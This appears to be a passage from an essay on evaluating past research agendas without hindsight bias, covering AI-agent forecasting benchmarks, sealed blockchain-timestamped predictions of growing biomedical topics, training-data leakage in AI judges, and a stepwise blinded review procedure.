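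In one planning task, an agent scored 0.892 for how well earlier papers supported its decision but only 0.200 for agreement with what happened next. It had ranked research on evaluating embodied AI, such as robots, last because the tools were immature. The reference answer ranked it first because the lack of mature tools was the main obstacle to progress. Human post-mortems can go wrong in the same way, so a verdict on an old agenda can be wrong even if it cites many papers accurately.

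Tian and colleagues made the agents check their reasoning before answering, for example by separating the cause of a problem from its symptoms. This raised agreement with later developments by 0.028 on average, a small but statistically clear gain.

The test mostly rewards predicting what researchers will do next rather than judging what they should do. A system asked in late 2023 to name a growing area of interpretability would have been right to choose SAEs, but that answer would not have shown that anyone was testing SAEs properly.

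### Bets that nobody can rewrite

*Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) separates tests on the past from predictions whose outcome nobody yet knows. Gracia's company sells lists of biomedical topics that its software predicts will grow. The software picks 20 topics a year. A topic counts as a champion if the annual number of papers about it triples within three years and reaches at least 100, and as a failure if that number falls by at least 30%.

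Gracia first ran the software on data from 2017 to 2022, which gave 120 places on the lists:

| How the topics were chosen | Champions | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all topics | 1.8 | 10.3 |
| At random from the software's own candidates | 26.7 | 15.1 |
| By the software | 85 | 3 |

The software found 47 times as many champions as a random choice from all topics, but only about three times as many as a random choice from its own candidates. Gracia uses the second comparison to judge the software's ranking. The same check would help with research agendas, because a funder whose agendas did well may have chosen skilfully or may have had unusually good applicants.

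These results are still retrospective, because Gracia developed the software over several months while knowing which topics had grown. He measured part of the advantage this can give. On an earlier version of the test, the best combination of methods chosen after seeing the scores found 88 champions, and the same procedure found 82 without using the scores.

He also discovered a worse mistake in how he had checked one revision of the software. He had used data up to 2025, so the software had information about the later decline in COVID-19 research when it assessed topics from 2021. Without that information, the revision did much worse.

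Gracia therefore bases any claim about future performance on six sealed lists. He computed a fingerprint of each list, a short code that would no longer match if the list changed, and used the Bitcoin blockchain to prove when the fingerprints existed. He will judge five of the lists in early 2029 and the sixth in early 2030. Only two of the lists come from exactly the software that found the 85 champions. If the software is as good as it looked, each of those two lists should contain about 14 champions, compared with four or five by chance. Gracia has promised to publish the result as a failure if the lists do no better than chance.

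The design has weaknesses, some of which Gracia points out himself. He has a financial interest in the result, and he has not published how the software works or how it picks its candidates. He sealed five of the lists more than a year after June 2025, when their data ends. Counting papers also favors fashionable topics, so a topic could become a champion even if most of the work on it was poor.

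Sealing predictions would still be useful for research agendas, because it takes little effort and keeps the predictions secret until someone opens them. MIRI could have sealed its expectations for its private programme in 2018 and revealed them in 2020, once it had decided which were safe to publish. Outsiders would then have known how far the programme fell short of what its leaders expected. DeepMind's SAE team could have sealed its prediction that SAEs would help on unfamiliar prompts, so that nobody would have to rely on the team's memory of it.

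### Judges who already know the ending

The main weakness of any reconstruction is that the judge may already know what happened. Experiments on hindsight bias showed that people cannot forget an outcome on request. An AI system may have learned the outcome during training, and removing later papers from its library does not undo that.

Tian and colleagues tried to avoid this by using only models whose stated knowledge ended before September 30, 2025. They also searched 5,000 answers from two of the models for the names of papers, methods and other things that appeared only after that date. They found 117 possible cases and confirmed none after checking them by hand. This is reassuring, but a model could have learned that a research direction had taken off and still not name anything from it. They acknowledge that they did not measure how much later material was in the training data.

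Using an older model reduces this risk but may produce worse judgments. Wen and colleagues gave the same training to GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021, and it was right on 53.7% of pairs, compared with 77% for the newer GPT-4.1. Part of the gap is probably due to the older model's weaker reasoning. A reviewer who wants to assess how SAEs looked in early 2023 may therefore have to choose between a capable model whose training data covers their later problems and an older model that lacks this information but cannot judge them well.

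Hindsight can also affect the questions. The experts who checked Tian's tasks had to make sure that someone could reasonably have worked out the answers from earlier papers, but the reference answers drew on later papers. A development may look easy to infer mainly because the person checking already knows it happened.

Even an archive can change. PubMed, the biomedical database that Gracia used, now lists papers from 2006 under a subject heading introduced in 2019. Someone searching under that heading would find what looks like an established field, though the papers' writers may not have thought of it as one.

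### A procedure for reviewing a finished agenda

No reviewer can avoid all these problems, but the order in which people see the evidence can reduce them. A review of a finished agenda could work like this:

1. Choose the date of the decision under review and gather documents written before it, such as proposals, early results, criticisms and forecasts. For DeepMind's SAE work, the date might be January 2024, when the team was about to spend much of the year on it.
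2. Find some reviewers who do not know the outcome. Ask them to write down whether success would have helped, how likely it was, whether the work could have detected failure, and whether the agenda was worth its cost. Give them a similar agenda that succeeded as well, or they may guess that they are looking at a failure. Ask reviewers who do know the outcome to judge the same documents.
3. Ask each reviewer for two realistic ways in which the opposite result could have come about. Those who know the outcome should explain how it could have been different, and those who do not should argue against their own prediction. Let them revise their answers.
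4. Only then show everyone the results, and ask what they reveal about the original decision that the documents did not.

The organizers can repeat the exercise with a later date to judge whether effort followed the evidence. For SAEs, they might choose the summer of 2024 and add what the team had learned by then.

Suppose the reviewers who do not know the outcome give the agenda a 30% chance of success on average, and those who know it give 12%. The 18-point gap is a rough estimate of how much hindsight has affected the second group, although with only a few reviewers in each group it could easily be due to chance. The organizers should start from the first group's judgment and then decide how much the failure ought to change it. Starting from the second group's would risk counting the failure twice.

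The procedure depends on which documents survive, and these are rarely a fair sample. People write proposals to win money, so they tend to leave out doubts that they would admit to a colleague. Criticism is more likely to survive if a well-known person published it. Open Philanthropy published its doubts about MIRI in 2016, but few funders do this. A reviewer who finds no recorded objections should not conclude that nobody had any.

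Keeping experts in a small field ignorant of the outcome is also nearly impossible. Almost anyone qualified to judge an SAE proposal from 2023 will have heard about DeepMind's results and would recognize the proposal even with the names removed. A statistician or neuroscientist might not know the outcome, but might also miss a flaw that was obvious to specialists at the time. The organizers can at least ask reviewers afterwards whether they recognized the work. Wen's team asked its specialists a similar question and discarded three of their 225 answers because the specialist had already read about both ideas. In a field of a few hundred people, the same rule might leave no expert answers.
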